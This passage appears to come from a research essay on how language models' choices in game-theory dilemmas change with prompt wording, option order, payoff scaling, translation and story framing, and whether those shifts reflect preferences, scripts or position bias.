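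The contrast between stories and tables in Cobben and colleagues' work is a more promising case for an override, because those models showed that they could find the self-interested move. But a model that finds that move and declines it because patients would suffer is acting on a preference. The disposition counts as an override only if it acts where the model has no such reason.

### Changes that leave nothing to interpret

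Experiments differ greatly in how much room they leave for a legitimate reason. The table sorts the main changes by that room.

| Change to the prompt | Reason it could give a careful player | Largest effects |
|---|---|---|
| Order of options in a dilemma | None | 58 points, Qwen3-14B |
| Prose or bullets for the same role | Almost none | 75 points, GPT-5.2 against itself |
| Every payoff multiplied | Only a concern that doesn't grow with the payoffs | 64 points, Grok 4.20 |
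| "Circle" for "Cooperate" | The moral tone of the words | 64 points, Qwen 32B |
| Translation | Connotations, or errors | 41 points in opposite directions, GPT-5.4 Nano |
| Story | Friends, bystanders, later consequences | 98% to 0%, Claude 4.5 Opus |
| Persona | A new goal | Any size can be reasonable |

The interpretation explanation accounts best for the results at the bottom of the table and for almost none of those at the top. Experiments with people are a useful check on the results at the top. In Capraro and Vanzo's dictator game, the order of the two options made no significant difference under any of the six verbs, and Kagel and Schley found no reliable effect of larger numbers.

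The script explanation doesn't predict the effects of order either. A model that recognized the dilemma in a story should give the remembered answer whether that answer comes first or second. A simpler explanation is a slight bias towards a position or letter, like the one that led Akata and colleagues to drop several small models. A model can have this bias and still understand the payoffs. If it is nearly indifferent between the options, the bias will reverse its answer, and at a temperature of 0 the reversal looks total. Robinson and Burden's models kept their choice in about four stories out of five, which fits a weak bias better than an inability to follow the story. Qwen3-14B's 58-point effect is too large for a weak bias to explain.

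A change in response to rescaled payoffs is slightly easier to justify. But a fixed dislike of betrayal predicts the opposite of what Grok did, so neither a belief nor a moral preference justifies its response. If Grok misread the fractions, it failed to represent the incentives, but not because it followed a script.

Varying how much a player gives up by cooperating can separate a preference from a habit. Someone who values cooperating will give up some points for it but not any number, whereas a habit needn't respond to the amount at all. In *FAIRGAME*, the four models defected least in the version where cooperating meant giving up the least, as a player with a preference would. Lorè and Heydari used only one set of payoffs, so their results for the friends story can't separate the two explanations. If they had raised the payoff for defecting on a friend from 10 to 1,000, betrayal would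 have been worth about 202 points, against 5 for cooperating, to the player described earlier who dislikes inequality, with β at 0.8. If GPT-4 still cooperated 99% of the time, it would be hard to describe it as weighing the friendship against the points.
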